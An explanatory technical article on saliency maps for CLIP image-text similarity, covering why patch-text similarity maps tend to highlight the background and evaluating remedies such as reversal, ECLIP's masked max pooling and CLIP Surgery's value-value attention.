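# Saliency maps for CLIP image-text similarity and the background-highlighting problem

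## What CLIP computes and what a heatmap of its score should show

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021 for scoring how well a text matches an image. An image encoder and a text encoder separately turn their inputs into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A photograph of a dog on a lawn should score higher with "a photo of a dog" than with "a photo of a piano", but the score is a single number for the whole image, so it does not show which part of the photograph is responsible.

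The usual way to find out is to draw a saliency map, a heatmap that rates each location in the image by its importance to the model's output. Many methods can draw one from CLIP, but the simplest often produces an inverted map, with high values on the lawn and low values on the dog. Whether such a map is wrong depends on how CLIP computes a score from pixels and on what the map is meant to show.

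### Training on whole images and whole captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768) and computes the score of every image with every text. Training raises the N scores of real pairs relative to the N² − N scores of wrong pairs. It multiplies all scores by a learned scale factor, then applies a softmax, which converts each image's scores into positive probabilities over the N texts that sum to 1. The loss is large when the true text gets a low probability. The same calculation is repeated for each text over the N images, and the final loss is the average of the two.

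This training procedure uses no boxes or masks, and no term in the loss refers to a location in the image. Anything in an image that helps pick out its caption from 32,767 others lowers the loss, whether it belongs to the object in the caption or to the background.

The text encoder also produces a single vector. It splits the text into word fragments, adds a marker at each end, and passes the sequence through a transformer, a network whose layers combine information from across the sequence. It then takes the top layer's vector at the closing marker, normalizes it, and applies a linear projection to get the text vector.

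A trained CLIP can classify images into categories without labelled examples of them, which Radford and colleagues call zero-shot classification. They put each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encoded the results, and chose the class with the highest score. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, this reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. The chosen class depends only on how the scores rank. If a patch of sky adds 0.02 to the image's score with every class name, all the scores rise but the chosen class stays the same. A heatmap of one score and a heatmap of the classification decision can therefore legitimately differ.

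### From patches to the class token

Three of the eight CLIP models that Radford and colleagues trained use a vision transformer as the image encoder, following the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). ViT-B/16, the example used here, takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels and cuts it into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. A linear map turns the colour values of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the encoder adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position, producing a patch token. The sequence also includes another vector, the class token. Its starting value is learned and is the same for every image, so it initially holds no information about the picture.

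The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, three learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value from every token. The layer compares the query q of a receiving token with the key kⱼ of every token j in the sequence, and the results decide how much of each value vⱼ the receiving token takes in:

output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ, where aⱼ = softmax over j of (q · kⱼ / √d)

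Here d is the length of the key vectors. ViT-B/16 runs this operation 12 times in parallel in every layer, in 12 attention heads with their own queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each, and a further matrix combines the results. The feed-forward step is a small two-layer network that processes every token on its own. Both steps have residual connections: the layer adds the step's output to the token and does not overwrite it. (A normalization precedes each step.)

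Tokens exchange information only through attention, which has no spatial limit. A token that started as a square of the dog's ear can take in values from the lawn in every layer. After 12 layers it still occupies the ear's place in the grid, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that its content is still mainly about the ear.

After the last layer, the encoder normalizes the class token and multiplies it by a projection matrix P, which reduces its 768 numbers to 512, the same length as the text vector. The result is the image vector. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the residual connections to write this vector as a sum of the class token's projected starting value and what each attention step and each feed-forward step added to it. The attention terms split further into one contribution per head and per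 token. This sum covers only direct contributions, and a patch also affects the image vector indirectly by changing other tokens that later layers read.

### The patch outputs that never reach the score

The last layer outputs 197 tokens, but only the class token is used to compute the score. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the final patch tokens play no part in CLIP's contrastive training or in its matching score. Information from the patches still reaches the score because the class token takes in their values in the last layer, but those values are computed from the patch tokens output by layer 11. Replacing all 196 final patch tokens with zeros would therefore leave the score unchanged, and the gradient of the score with respect to them, the rate at which the score changes when they change, is exactly zero.

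Training therefore put no pressure on these outputs to be meaningful. It did shape the last layer's keys and values for the patches, because they feed into the class token. The layer's queries for the patches do not affect the loss. Its feed-forward network was trained only on class tokens, although it processes patch tokens too.

A final patch token can still be compared with a text, because it has the right length for the projection P. Doing this for every patch gives the patch-text similarity map. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, regard this map as the most direct cue to CLIP's behaviour, since it needs no gradients or other extra operations. They scale the projected patch tokens and the text vector to length 1, take the dot product of each token with the text vector, arrange the results in the patch grid,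 enlarge the grid to the size of the image, and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. Because of the rescaling, every map has a hottest spot, even for a text that matches nothing in the image. The comparison is also routine in segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026), for example, takes its dense features from the projected final patch tokens and compares each with the class names. Zhao and colleagues object that such a map, as an explanation, may highlight features that the prediction never used. The prediction never uses the unmodified final patch tokens, although a hot token may still resemble something that the class token received by another route.

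### The ResNet version

The other five CLIP models use a ResNet, a convolutional network that slides small filters over the image. Its last convolutional layer outputs a grid of locations with a few thousand channels. Each channel has one number per location that registers some visual pattern. An ordinary ResNet averages each channel over the grid. CLIP replaces this averaging with an attention-pooling layer, which Bu and Gandelsman (2025) describe in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*. The layer computes the average of all locations, puts it in front of the sequence as an extra token, adds position vectors, and runs one multi-head attention step. It returns only the output at the extra token, which is a weighted sum over heads and locations, as in the transformer.

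Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, list only two differences between this pooling and a transformer layer: the query comes from the average instead of a class token, and the pooling has no residual connection. They also note that training shaped only the average's query, and say this is why a naive attempt to read the outputs at the other locations failed. *DenseCLIP* (2021) also observes that CLIP's usual training neglects those outputs.

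So the ResNet also has unused outputs, but they come from the pooling layer rather than the convolutional grid that enters it. The grid feeds the score and receives gradients, which makes it a natural layer for a heatmap. Earlier layers are harder to use. Bu and Gandelsman point out that the ResNet applies a non-linear function (ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero) after every residual addition, so the contributions of earlier layers do not simply add up to the image vector.

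### Heatmaps as weighted sums of channels

Most of the methods for CLIP descend from the class activation map, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised for convolutional classifiers. Let fₖ(x, y) be the value of channel k at location (x, y) in the last convolutional layer. Their networks pool each channel over all locations and then take a weighted sum, with a weight wₖ for each channel that depends on the class. The class score is

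S = Σₖ wₖ Σₓ,ᵧ fₖ(x, y) = Σₓ,ᵧ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

The second form only changes the order of addition, and its inner sum is the heatmap:

M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

Suppose a location has the value 3 in a channel for wheels and 1 in a channel for fur, and the weights of these channels for the class "car" are 2 and −1. The location's heat for "car" is then 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The heats of all locations add up to the class score, apart from a constant that can be left out of the network, so each location's heat is exactly what it contributes to the score at that layer.

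The guarantee requires plain pooling followed directly by a linear layer, and CLIP has neither plain pooling nor a fixed set of class weights. Later methods keep the formula but take the channels fₖ from a chosen layer and find the weights in some other way. They often set negative totals to zero so that the map keeps only evidence in favour. *Grad-CAM* (2016), the best known of them, derives the weights from the gradients of the output. The patch-text similarity map also fits the formula, with the 512 coordinates of the projected patch tokens as the channels and the 512 coordinates of the text vector as the weights, but its values do not add up to CLIP's score.

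### Finding the object or explaining the score

A saliency map can be judged on localization, which means the heat should cover the object that the text names, or on faithfulness, which means the heat should lie on the regions that change the model's output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) illustrates the difference with a car on a road. If a classifier relies partly on the road to recognize the car, a correct explanation puts heat on the road, but that heat lowers its score when it is compared with a human-drawn box around the car. The paper also mentions a model that detects cows by the grass.

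Papers on CLIP differ on how to judge a heatmap. Li and colleagues treat heat on the background as a defect because it contradicts human perception, and they measure success by how well the map finds the foreground. Zhao and colleagues also report localization, but they caution that it does not measure faithfulness, which is whether the map shows what affects the score. Suppose a map for "dog" highlights the lawn. If covering the lawn leaves the score unchanged, the map is wrong by both standards. If covering it lowers the score, the map still localizes the dog poorly, but it correctly marks the lawn as affecting the score. Telling these cases apart requires altering the image and running CLIP again.

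Intersection over union (IoU), a common measure of localization, divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions by their combined area. If the hot region covers 60 patches, the dog covers 50 and 40 are common to both, the IoU is 40/70, or about 0.57. Papers usually report the mean over classes or images, called mIoU. A heatmap has no definite boundary, so its IoU also depends on the cut-off used to define the predicted region. In the original CAM work, Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the maximum, whereas *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* tries a range of background thresholds on one dataset and reports the best result.

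*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which needs no cut-off. A map scores a hit if its hottest point lies inside the object's box or mask, and the result is the share of maps that score a hit. A map that peaks on the dog's nose scores a hit even if most of its heat lies on the lawn.

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests of faithfulness that use no human annotation. Deletion removes pixels from the image, hottest first, and tracks the model's output. A small area under the resulting curve is good. For example, if blanking the hottest tenth of the pixels cuts the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.2, those pixels mattered to the output. Insertion adds pixels to an empty or blurred canvas in the same order, and a large area is good, as when the hottest tenth alone raises the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.7.

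Both tests show the model images unlike any photograph, and the choice of filler affects the outcome. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas may look like a balloon to a classifier, so they inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the image. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and stays near it for the first steps, whereas insertion starts far away. The two tests also favour different maps. Insertion gives higher scores to spread-out maps, which bring in more secondary evidence early on.

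IMD, insertion minus deletion, combines the two curves. Zhao and colleagues change 0.5% of the pixels in each of 100 steps, so each curve covers half of the image. They then average the difference between the insertion and deletion results. With a mean accuracy of 0.40 for insertion and 0.25 for deletion, IMD is 0.15. Higher is better, and a negative value means the model did better, on average, without the hottest pixels than with only those pixels.

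In their ImageNet test, the curve plots zero-shot accuracy over 1,000 class names, while the heatmap explains a single image-text score. A region that raises the scores of "dog" and every other class by the same amount contributes to the "dog" score but doesn't change the accuracy, so finding that region doesn't improve a map's IMD in this form.

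## Why comparing each patch with the text highlights the background

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, mapped patch-text similarity in five CLIP models and found that, in all five, the background scored higher on average than the named object. Their fix, ECLIP (Explainable CLIP), trains a small addition to the network. In 2023, Li and colleagues proposed CLIP Surgery, which changes the attention inside the network and requires no training. The two papers explain the background highlighting differently, and several other groups favour a third explanation.

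### How the map turns cosines into heat

Let xᵢ be the final token of patch i, P CLIP's projection and t the text vector. The map starts from the cosine similarity sᵢ of Pxᵢ and t, and its final rescaling turns the lowest value into 0 and the highest into 1:

M = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Suppose a photograph consists of three equal regions, a dog, some grass and the sky, and the text is "dog". The patches on the dog have a cosine of 0.17 with the text, those on the grass 0.21 and those on the sky 0.19. To get each patch's heat, we subtract the lowest cosine, 0.17, and divide by the range, 0.04, so the map for "dog" gives the dog the lowest heat, 0, while the sky gets 0.5 and the grass 1.

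Li and colleagues introduced the mean score contrast (mSC) to measure this. For one image and one class, it is the average heat on the object minus the average heat everywhere else. They average this difference over all images that contain the class, then over classes, and give the result as a percentage between −100% and 100%. In the example, the object's average is 0 and the background's is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, so the mSC is −75%.

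The rescaling has a large effect on this number. Cosines of 0.199, 0.201 and 0.200 hardly differ, but they would give the same map and the same −75%. A strongly negative mSC shows that the order of the regions is wrong, but their raw similarities may be almost equal.

### The size of the inversion

In the CLIP Surgery paper, Li and colleagues measured the raw map for five CLIP models on four datasets with human-drawn masks. All twenty values of mSC (in %) are negative:

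| Image encoder | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.50 | −27.88 | −14.02 | −19.17 |
| ResNet-101 | −23.30 | −23.48 | −9.90 | −17.31 |
| ViT-B/32 | −21.86 | −24.06 | −17.68 | −21.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | −18.84 | −19.86 | −16.73 | −23.37 |
| ViT-L/14 | −18.34 | −24.42 | −20.26 | −27.51 |

The inversion thus occurs in both families of image encoder, and the larger transformer does no better than the smaller ones. All five models do somewhat better on PASCAL Context than on VOC 2012, possibly because PASCAL Context also labels regions that usually count as background, such as grass and sky, so highlighting them is correct.

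Intersection over union (IoU) is a poor way to detect this fault. In the ECLIP paper, Li and colleagues tried cut-offs in steps of 0.01 for each image and kept the one that best fitted the object's mask. When a map is inverted, the best cut-off may be so low that it marks the entire image, and the IoU is then the share of the image that the object covers. This would explain why the mIoU on VOC 2012 is between 17.3% and 18.0% for all five models, while their mSC ranges from −18.55% to −27.07%.

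Other groups have since found the same pattern without the rescaling. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, used RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs in which each phrase refers to one object and a mask marks that object. For each image, they ranked the 576 patch tokens of a CLIP ViT-L/14 by similarity to the phrase. The tokens that lay mostly on the object were concentrated near the bottom of the ranking. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the values, so it can't have caused the inversion. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, compared patches with the separate word vectors inside the text encoder instead of the single text vector. They also found that the words for an object had low similarity to the patches that contained it.

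### Reversing the map

The simplest way to correct an inverted map is to replace every heat value M with 1 − M, which Li and colleagues call RCLIP (Reversed CLIP). In the example, the dog now gets 1, the grass 0 and the sky 0.5, and the mSC becomes +75%.

If the object's average heat is a and the background's is b, reversal turns them into 1 − a and 1 − b, so the difference changes from a − b to b − a. RCLIP's positive mSC is therefore the original measurement with the opposite sign, and it isn't independent evidence that the method works. For ViT-B/16 on VOC 2012, the paper gives −18.55% before reversal and 18.56% after, which agree up to rounding. The CLIP Surgery paper lists −19.86% for the same model's raw map and 18.51% for RCLIP. Reversal alone can't change the magnitude, so these two figures probably come from slightly different runs.

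The raw map evidently contains a good deal of information about where the object is, but with the wrong sign. Reversing it raises mIoU on VOC 2012 from 17.46% to 36.32% for ViT-B/16, with no training. Averaged over three datasets, the reversed map (RCLIP) reaches 36.13%, against 19.09% and 29.53% for the two gradient-based methods in the same comparison.

Some recent methods for reducing computation in vision-language models use this effect. These models pass hundreds of patch tokens from CLIP to a language model, and dropping some of them saves computation. Lee and Choi keep the patches least similar to the user's text, rather than the most similar, plus some tokens for context. *AnchorPrune* (2026) compares ranking by similarity with ranking by negated similarity in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, with all other settings equal. Negating the similarity raised the score on POPE,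 which tests whether a model correctly reports which objects are present, from 80.2 to 85.8. It made almost no difference on TextVQA, which asks about writing in images (56.0 against 56.1).

Reversal is harder to defend as an explanation of CLIP. It inverts every map, including those that were already right, and there can be many of these even when the average is negative. It also doesn't explain why low similarity to "dog" should indicate a dog.

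### Spots that appear without any text

A second fault of patch-text maps is that they show small, isolated hot spots in places unrelated to the text. Li and colleagues compared these maps with the map for an empty text, which consists only of the start and end markers, and found very similar spots. On PASCAL Context, the maps for labels present in the image were also numerically close to the empty-text map.

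An empty text names nothing, so this heat can't be a response to a word. Li and colleagues suggest that only a few of CLIP's features matter for any one class, and that the many remaining features add much the same pattern whatever the text is. CLIP Surgery accordingly subtracts what the maps for different texts have in common. (Another line of work links such spots to outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with abnormally large values.)

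Li and colleagues treat the spots and the inversion as separate faults, but shared heat could in principle cause both. Suppose the empty text has cosines of 0.13 with the dog, 0.20 with the grass and 0.18 with the sky. Subtracting these from the cosines for "dog" leaves 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which makes the dog the hottest region. Their ablation doesn't show whether this happens in CLIP, because they removed the shared heat only after changing the attention.

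### The case against pooling

In the ECLIP paper, Li and colleagues trace the inversion to pooling, the step that condenses the vectors of all locations into one image vector. To rule out the quality of the image encoder as the cause, they first replaced its weights with those of DINO, a vision transformer that learned from images alone and whose attention follows objects much more closely than CLIP's. The resulting map still highlighted the background. This suggests that a better encoder isn't enough to fix the inversion, although the evidence is an example image rather than a measurement.

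They then froze CLIP's ViT-B/16, added a new linear projection for the image and another for the text, and trained only these two on about three million image-text pairs. They did this three times, each time with a different way of making the image vector:

- CLIP's original attention pooling gave an mSC of −13.86%.
- Average pooling, which takes the mean of each channel over all patches, gave −4.11%.
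- Max pooling, which takes the largest value of each channel over all patches, gave +16.67%.

Attention pooling is a weighted average, so the authors conclude that averaging causes the problem, through what they call semantic shift. For each of the 512 channels, they marked the location whose value is closest to the pooled value. Under max pooling the marks cluster together, while under average or attention pooling they spread out, and many cross the object's outline. On VOC 2012, an average of 193.5 channels moved from object to background or from background to object. For objects that cover between a quarter and three quarters of the image, the average was 248.3, nearly half of all channels.

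This count is weak evidence. The location closest to an average is by construction not the peak, so the marks would spread out in almost any network. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues devised the class activation map for networks that also used average pooling, and their maps located objects well. Li and colleagues leave open why CLIP would be more sensitive to pooling than networks that only handle images.

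The result for average pooling is more informative than the count. Here the final patch tokens do enter the image vector, and the training adjusts the projection to them directly. If the only problem were that CLIP's own projection had never been trained on patches, this should have cured the inversion. It made the inversion smaller but did not remove it. The arithmetic of averages suggests why. Apart from the scaling of vector lengths, the similarity between the text and the average patch equals the average of the patches' similarities:

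(1/N) Σᵢ Pxᵢ · t = [(1/N) Σᵢ Pxᵢ] · t

In the example, the values 0.17, 0.21 and 0.19 have the same mean as 0.21, 0.17 and 0.19, so a loss that depends only on the mean is the same for both arrangements. With a frozen encoder, the new projection can still use whatever made the grass resemble "dog".

The encoder was also frozen in the successful max pooling run, so the final patch tokens must already contain enough information to rank the object above the background. CLIP's usual projection fails to extract it.

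Two other groups compared kinds of pooling under different conditions. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, trained the encoders as well, starting the image encoder from DINO. Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024), in *DINOv2 Meets Text*, froze DINOv2, a successor of DINO, and trained a text encoder to match it. Both measured segmentation, where each patch gets the class name with the highest similarity. The order is the same in all three studies:

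| Image encoder | Measure | Class token or attention | Average | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frozen | mSC | −13.86 | −4.11 | +16.67 |
| DINO start, trained further | mIoU on VOC | 4.0 | 11.6 | 50.8 |
| DINOv2, frozen | mIoU on ADE20K | 8.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |

Ranasinghe and colleagues suspect that max pooling helps because it sends each training signal to a single location. If so, the simplest way to match the word "dog" across many captioned photographs of dogs in different places is to use the locations that contain dogs. Freezing the image encoder cut their max-pooling result from 50.8% to 10.4%, so much of the benefit in their set-up came from changes inside the encoder.

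The segmentation results are only indirect evidence about the inversion, because segmentation compares class names at one patch, while the heatmap compares patches for one text. Suppose a patch on the dog has a cosine of 0.17 with "dog" and 0.15 with "grass", and a patch on the lawn has 0.21 with "dog" and 0.24 with "grass". Segmentation labels both patches correctly, but the heatmap for "dog" is inverted because the lawn patch has a higher cosine with "dog" than the dog patch does.

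There is also direct evidence that average pooling doesn't have to leave the patches misaligned with the text. Jose and colleagues got 18.2% on ADE20K, slightly more than with max pooling, by training on the class token and the patch average side by side. *Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Patch Aligned Contrastive Learning* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced PACL, which uses a weighted average whose weights depend on the text. PACL computes the similarity of each patch to the text, turns these similarities into weights that sum to 1, and compares the weighted sum of the patches with the text. A caption about a dog can then match only if the patches that resemble "dog" together form a vector close to the caption's. With frozen CLIP encoders, PACL raised the mIoU on VOC from 8.4% to 72.3%. It trained a small non-linear network on about 30 million pairs, which gave it advantages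 over the linear projections in the ECLIP test.

### Attention between unrelated regions

The CLIP Surgery paper attributes the problem to attention inside the network. Ordinary attention computes queries, keys and values with different learned matrices, and Li and colleagues argue that without local supervision these matrices connect patches with unrelated content. Patches on the dog and the lawn may therefore exchange information, after which the token at the lawn's position carries content about the dog.

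To test this they took the patch with the highest heat and looked at its attention in the last layer. Their measure, mFSR, is the share of that attention which falls on the object:

mFSR = Σ A·G / Σ A

where A is the attention paid to each location, averaged over heads, and G is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. (The sums run over all locations, and the final figure is a mean over images and classes.) If the hottest patch gives 30% of its attention to the dog and 70% to the lawn, the value is 0.3. With ordinary attention, only a few images passed each threshold they set for this share. With value-value attention, which compares the patches' values with each other, most did.

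A low mFSR can mean either that attention jumps between unrelated regions or merely that the starting patch was on the background. In an inverted map the hottest patch usually lies on the background, and a lawn patch would have an mFSR of zero even if it attended only to other lawn patches.

An intervention provides much better evidence. Using value-value attention in the last layer alone, without retraining, raised the mSC on PASCAL Context from −16.73% to 29.13%, so the object now received more heat than the background. The projection was still the one that CLIP had learned through its class token. This counts against pooling as the immediate cause of the inversion, at least in ViT-B/16, because the projection can work correctly on patches when the last layer's attention outputs them in a suitable form.

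Li and colleagues also attribute the problem to the feed-forward networks. Using ViT-B/16 on VOC 2012, they took what each attention step and each feed-forward step adds to the class token, projected it, and computed its cosine with the texts for the objects in the image. The feed-forward steps were generally further from the correct texts than the attention steps. The first three had cosines close to those of wrong labels, and the last had a cosine of 0.1231, well below the level for wrong labels. They interpret this to mean that feed-forward steps push the representation towards wrong classes.

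The data don't fully support that reading. The measurements are of the class token, while the map uses patch tokens. A low but positive cosine also means that the step's own contribution still points slightly towards the text. The finding is a reason to try leaving these steps out, but it doesn't by itself explain why the map highlights the background more than the object.

### Outputs that training never shaped

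The third explanation is that CLIP's score never uses the final patch tokens. Mukhoti and colleagues, Jose and colleagues, and *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) all attribute the poor match between patches and text to the contrastive loss, which aligns only the two global vectors. *TIPSv2* (2026) describes aligning patches with text as something that vision-language models beyond the original CLIP still struggle with, and improves the alignment by training a student model on a teacher's patch outputs.

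Mukhoti and colleagues measured the problem by comparing each patch in VOC with the names of the dataset's classes and counting how often the best match was right. Accuracy was 52.49% for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and only 27.91% for the larger ViT-L/14, even though the larger model is better at classifying whole images. After PACL training, the figures were 96.51% and 95.33%.

Another test left out the text and checked whether patches with similar vectors show the same class. CLIP's encoder did better than DINO's. CLIP's patch tokens are therefore well organized among themselves but lack a correct relation to the text vector. This is compatible with the account in the CLIP Surgery paper, because dog patches that all take in the lawn in the same way would still resemble each other.

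The two accounts also support each other. CLIP's loss does not depend on the patches' queries in the last layer, so training did not optimize what the patches attend to there. This can explain why the last layer's attention could go wrong, and value-value attention bypasses the same part of the network.

It doesn't explain the direction of the error. If nothing had shaped the outputs, we might expect maps with no pattern and an mSC near zero, but all twenty values in the table are clearly negative. Something must make background patches more similar to the text than object patches are.

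Background patches seem to carry information about the image as a whole, while patches on the object keep more of their local detail. Lee and Choi found that patches on the object are unusually dissimilar to the text and, to a lesser degree, to the class token, which is CLIP's summary of the whole image. If the patches most similar to the class token tend to lie off the object, a text that fits the image will tend to match those patches too. Errors in per-patch classification provide similar evidence. In an example from Ranasinghe and colleagues, a CLIP model labels every location in a photograph of a bird as "bird", including the background. Mukhoti and colleagues observed that CLIP's segmentations mostly name the right classes but put them in the wrong places.

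Lee and Choi argue that patches on the object receive less of the training signal that pulls the image vector towards the text, and so remain further from it. This signal passes from the class token to each patch in proportion to the class token's attention to that patch. But the final patch outputs lie outside this path and receive no training signal, so the mechanism could only work indirectly, through earlier layers and shared weights.

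They also point to the text encoder. The text vector comes from the closing marker, and 0.68 of that marker's last-layer attention goes to the opening marker, while only 0.14 goes to the words that describe the object. They take this to mean that the text vector contains little content. This could help explain why maps for different texts look alike, but it is less convincing as a cause of the inversion. CLIP classifies images accurately with the same text vectors, and a vague text vector does not explain why the lawn is hotter than the dog.

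The experiments best support the last layer's attention as the immediate cause of the background highlighting in the transformer models. A plausible reason for this behavior is that the layer's patch outputs receive no training. Pooling matters because it determines which outputs are trained and how. The least settled question is why the background carries so much of the information about the whole image.

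### Masked max pooling

ECLIP, the remedy in the 2022 paper, builds on the success of max pooling. Li and colleagues keep all of CLIP frozen and train a new pair of linear projections, as in their pooling test. They also add a mask that favours the main objects in the image. The mask is the attention over the patches in DINO's last layer, averaged over the heads. They multiply each patch token by its mask value, then take the maximum of each channel.

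Suppose a channel has the value 2 on the dog and 3 on the lawn. Plain max pooling picks the lawn's 3. Multiplying by a mask of 0.9 on the dog and 0.2 on the lawn changes the values to 1.8 and 0.6, so max pooling picks the dog's 1.8. The mask marks regions that stand out, regardless of which object the caption names. The link to particular words comes from the contrastive loss.

Training ran for 10 epochs on the three million image-caption pairs of Google's Conceptual Captions. ECLIP needs the mask only during training. To draw a map, it compares patches with the text as usual, but with the new projections.

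For ViT-B/16, max pooling without a mask gave an mIoU of 35.45% and an mSC of 16.67%. The DINO mask raised these to 45.52% and 26.16%, and a mask from MoCo v3, another model trained without labels, did nearly as well. ECLIP's average mSC ranges from 22.56% to 31.89% over three datasets and all five CLIP models, compared with −23.91% to −19.13% for the raw maps. Classification is unaffected because CLIP still uses its original projections for it.

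The two tasks were kept apart for good reason. Training CLIP with max pooling from the start was expected to harm recognition, and Ranasinghe and colleagues' model was indeed less accurate on ImageNet with max pooling (42.3%) than with a class token (46.0%).

ECLIP doesn't always beat RCLIP, the simple reversal, which requires no training. On COCO 2017 with ViT-B/16, RCLIP has higher mIoU (24.80% against 23.39%) and mSC (22.30% against 17.77%). In the CLIP Surgery paper's rerun with the same model, RCLIP also scores higher on PASCAL Context.

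A more basic objection is that an ECLIP map shows how well each patch matches the text under projections that CLIP never uses for its score. These projections are trained with hints from a different model about where objects are. Li and colleagues themselves argued in 2023 that methods that add layers or further training do not explain the original CLIP, so their next method uses only the weights that CLIP already has.

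## CLIP Surgery: changing attention and subtracting shared features

CLIP Surgery keeps all of CLIP's weights but changes how the network uses them when it draws a map. Architecture surgery changes the attention that produces the patch tokens, which corrects the inversion. Feature surgery subtracts the heat that a patch shows regardless of the text, which removes isolated hot spots. Li, Wang and colleagues first described the method in *CLIP Surgery for Better Explainability with Enhancement in Open-Vocabulary Tasks* (2023), and Li and colleagues published a revised version with further experiments in *Pattern Recognition* in 2025.

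### Comparing values with values

Let Q, K and V be the matrices that hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, with one token per row. An ordinary attention head computes

softmax(s · QKᵀ) V

where s is 1/√d, or 1/8 for the 64-number heads of ViT-B/16, and the softmax applies to each row. Architecture surgery replaces this with value-value attention:

softmax(s · VVᵀ) V

Each patch's output is still a weighted average of the same values, but the weights are different. Suppose a patch on a dog has a scaled dot product of 3 with itself, 2 with another patch on the dog and 0 with a patch on the lawn. The softmax turns these into weights of about 70%, 26% and 4%.

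Li and colleagues argue that a patch compared in this way is most similar to itself, followed by nearby or similar patches. This is strictly true only if all values have the same length, because a longer vector in a similar direction can give a larger dot product. Their released code, xmed-lab's *CLIP Surgery*, can scale the values to equal length, but neither the ResNets nor the transformers use this option.

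The values may not be essential to the method. *Grounding Everything* (2023) compared queries with queries and keys with keys, and both worked as well as value-value attention or better. The method seems to work because both sides of the comparison come from the same learned matrix, so patches with similar content attend to each other.

### Why there is a second path

Changing the attention in several layers can introduce errors that grow from layer to layer. Layer 8 was trained on the output that layer 7 produces with ordinary attention, so if layer 7 uses value-value attention instead, layer 8 receives unfamiliar input.

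CLIP Surgery avoids this by running two paths. The original path is ordinary CLIP. With X_l for the tokens that enter layer l, A for ordinary attention and F for the feed-forward step, it computes

X′_l = X_l + A(X_l)

X_(l+1) = X′_l + F(X′_l)

The second path starts at layer 7. It uses value-value attention, B, and has no feed-forward steps:

Y_8 = X_7 + B(X_7)

Y_(l+1) = Y_l + B(X_l) for l = 8 to 12

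B always takes its input from the original path, so every layer receives the kind of tokens it saw in training. The second path only adds up the results:

Y_13 = X_7 + B(X_7) + B(X_8) + … + B(X_12)

CLIP's usual final normalization and projection P then turn the patch tokens in Y_13 into vectors that can be compared with the text. The class token still comes from the original path, so CLIP's score stays the same. The feed-forward steps still run on the original path, so they affect the inputs to B. The second path omits only what they would add directly from layer 7 onwards.

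A ResNet has just one attention step, the pooling layer at the end, so CLIP Surgery changes only that layer.

Li and colleagues tested these choices on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16:

| Version | mSC (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw CLIP | −16.73 |
| Value-value attention in the last layer only | 29.13 |
| Value-value attention in several layers, one path | −7.73 |
| Second path with attention and feed-forward steps | 32.30 |
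| Second path with feed-forward steps only | −4.28 |
| Second path with attention only | 34.32 |

Changing several layers on a single path leaves the map inverted, but making the same change on a second path corrects it. Leaving out the feed-forward steps adds another two points, a modest gain given that Li and colleagues partly blame these steps for the poor maps.

A separate ablation gives 31.15% for architecture surgery alone and 34.32% for both operations together. The last row of the table therefore seems to include feature surgery, and the other altered versions may too. Either way, changing only the last layer achieves at least about nine tenths of the improvement. The second path's starting layer also matters little. On COCO 2017, the mSC varied by only 0.42 points across starting layers 1 to 10.

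### A map from a path that CLIP does not use

The main objection to architecture surgery is that the second path, like raw CLIP's final patch tokens, is not used to compute CLIP's score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's parameters stay frozen but argue that modifying the architecture still makes the explanation less interpretable.

Li and colleagues stress that they copy all parameters from the official CLIP, train nothing and preserve the original output. They conclude that users can get interpretability without losing performance. The lack of training sets the method apart from ECLIP, which learns new projections. But an unchanged score shows only that the method does not harm CLIP, not that the map explains the score.

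A better defence, based on the equations, is that in layers 7 to 12 the second path collects the same patch values as the class token and passes them through the same output matrix. A hot patch therefore indicates that content resembling the text was available to the class token. How much of this content the class token took in depends on its own query, which the map ignores, so a patch on the dog can be hot even if the class token gave it almost no weight.

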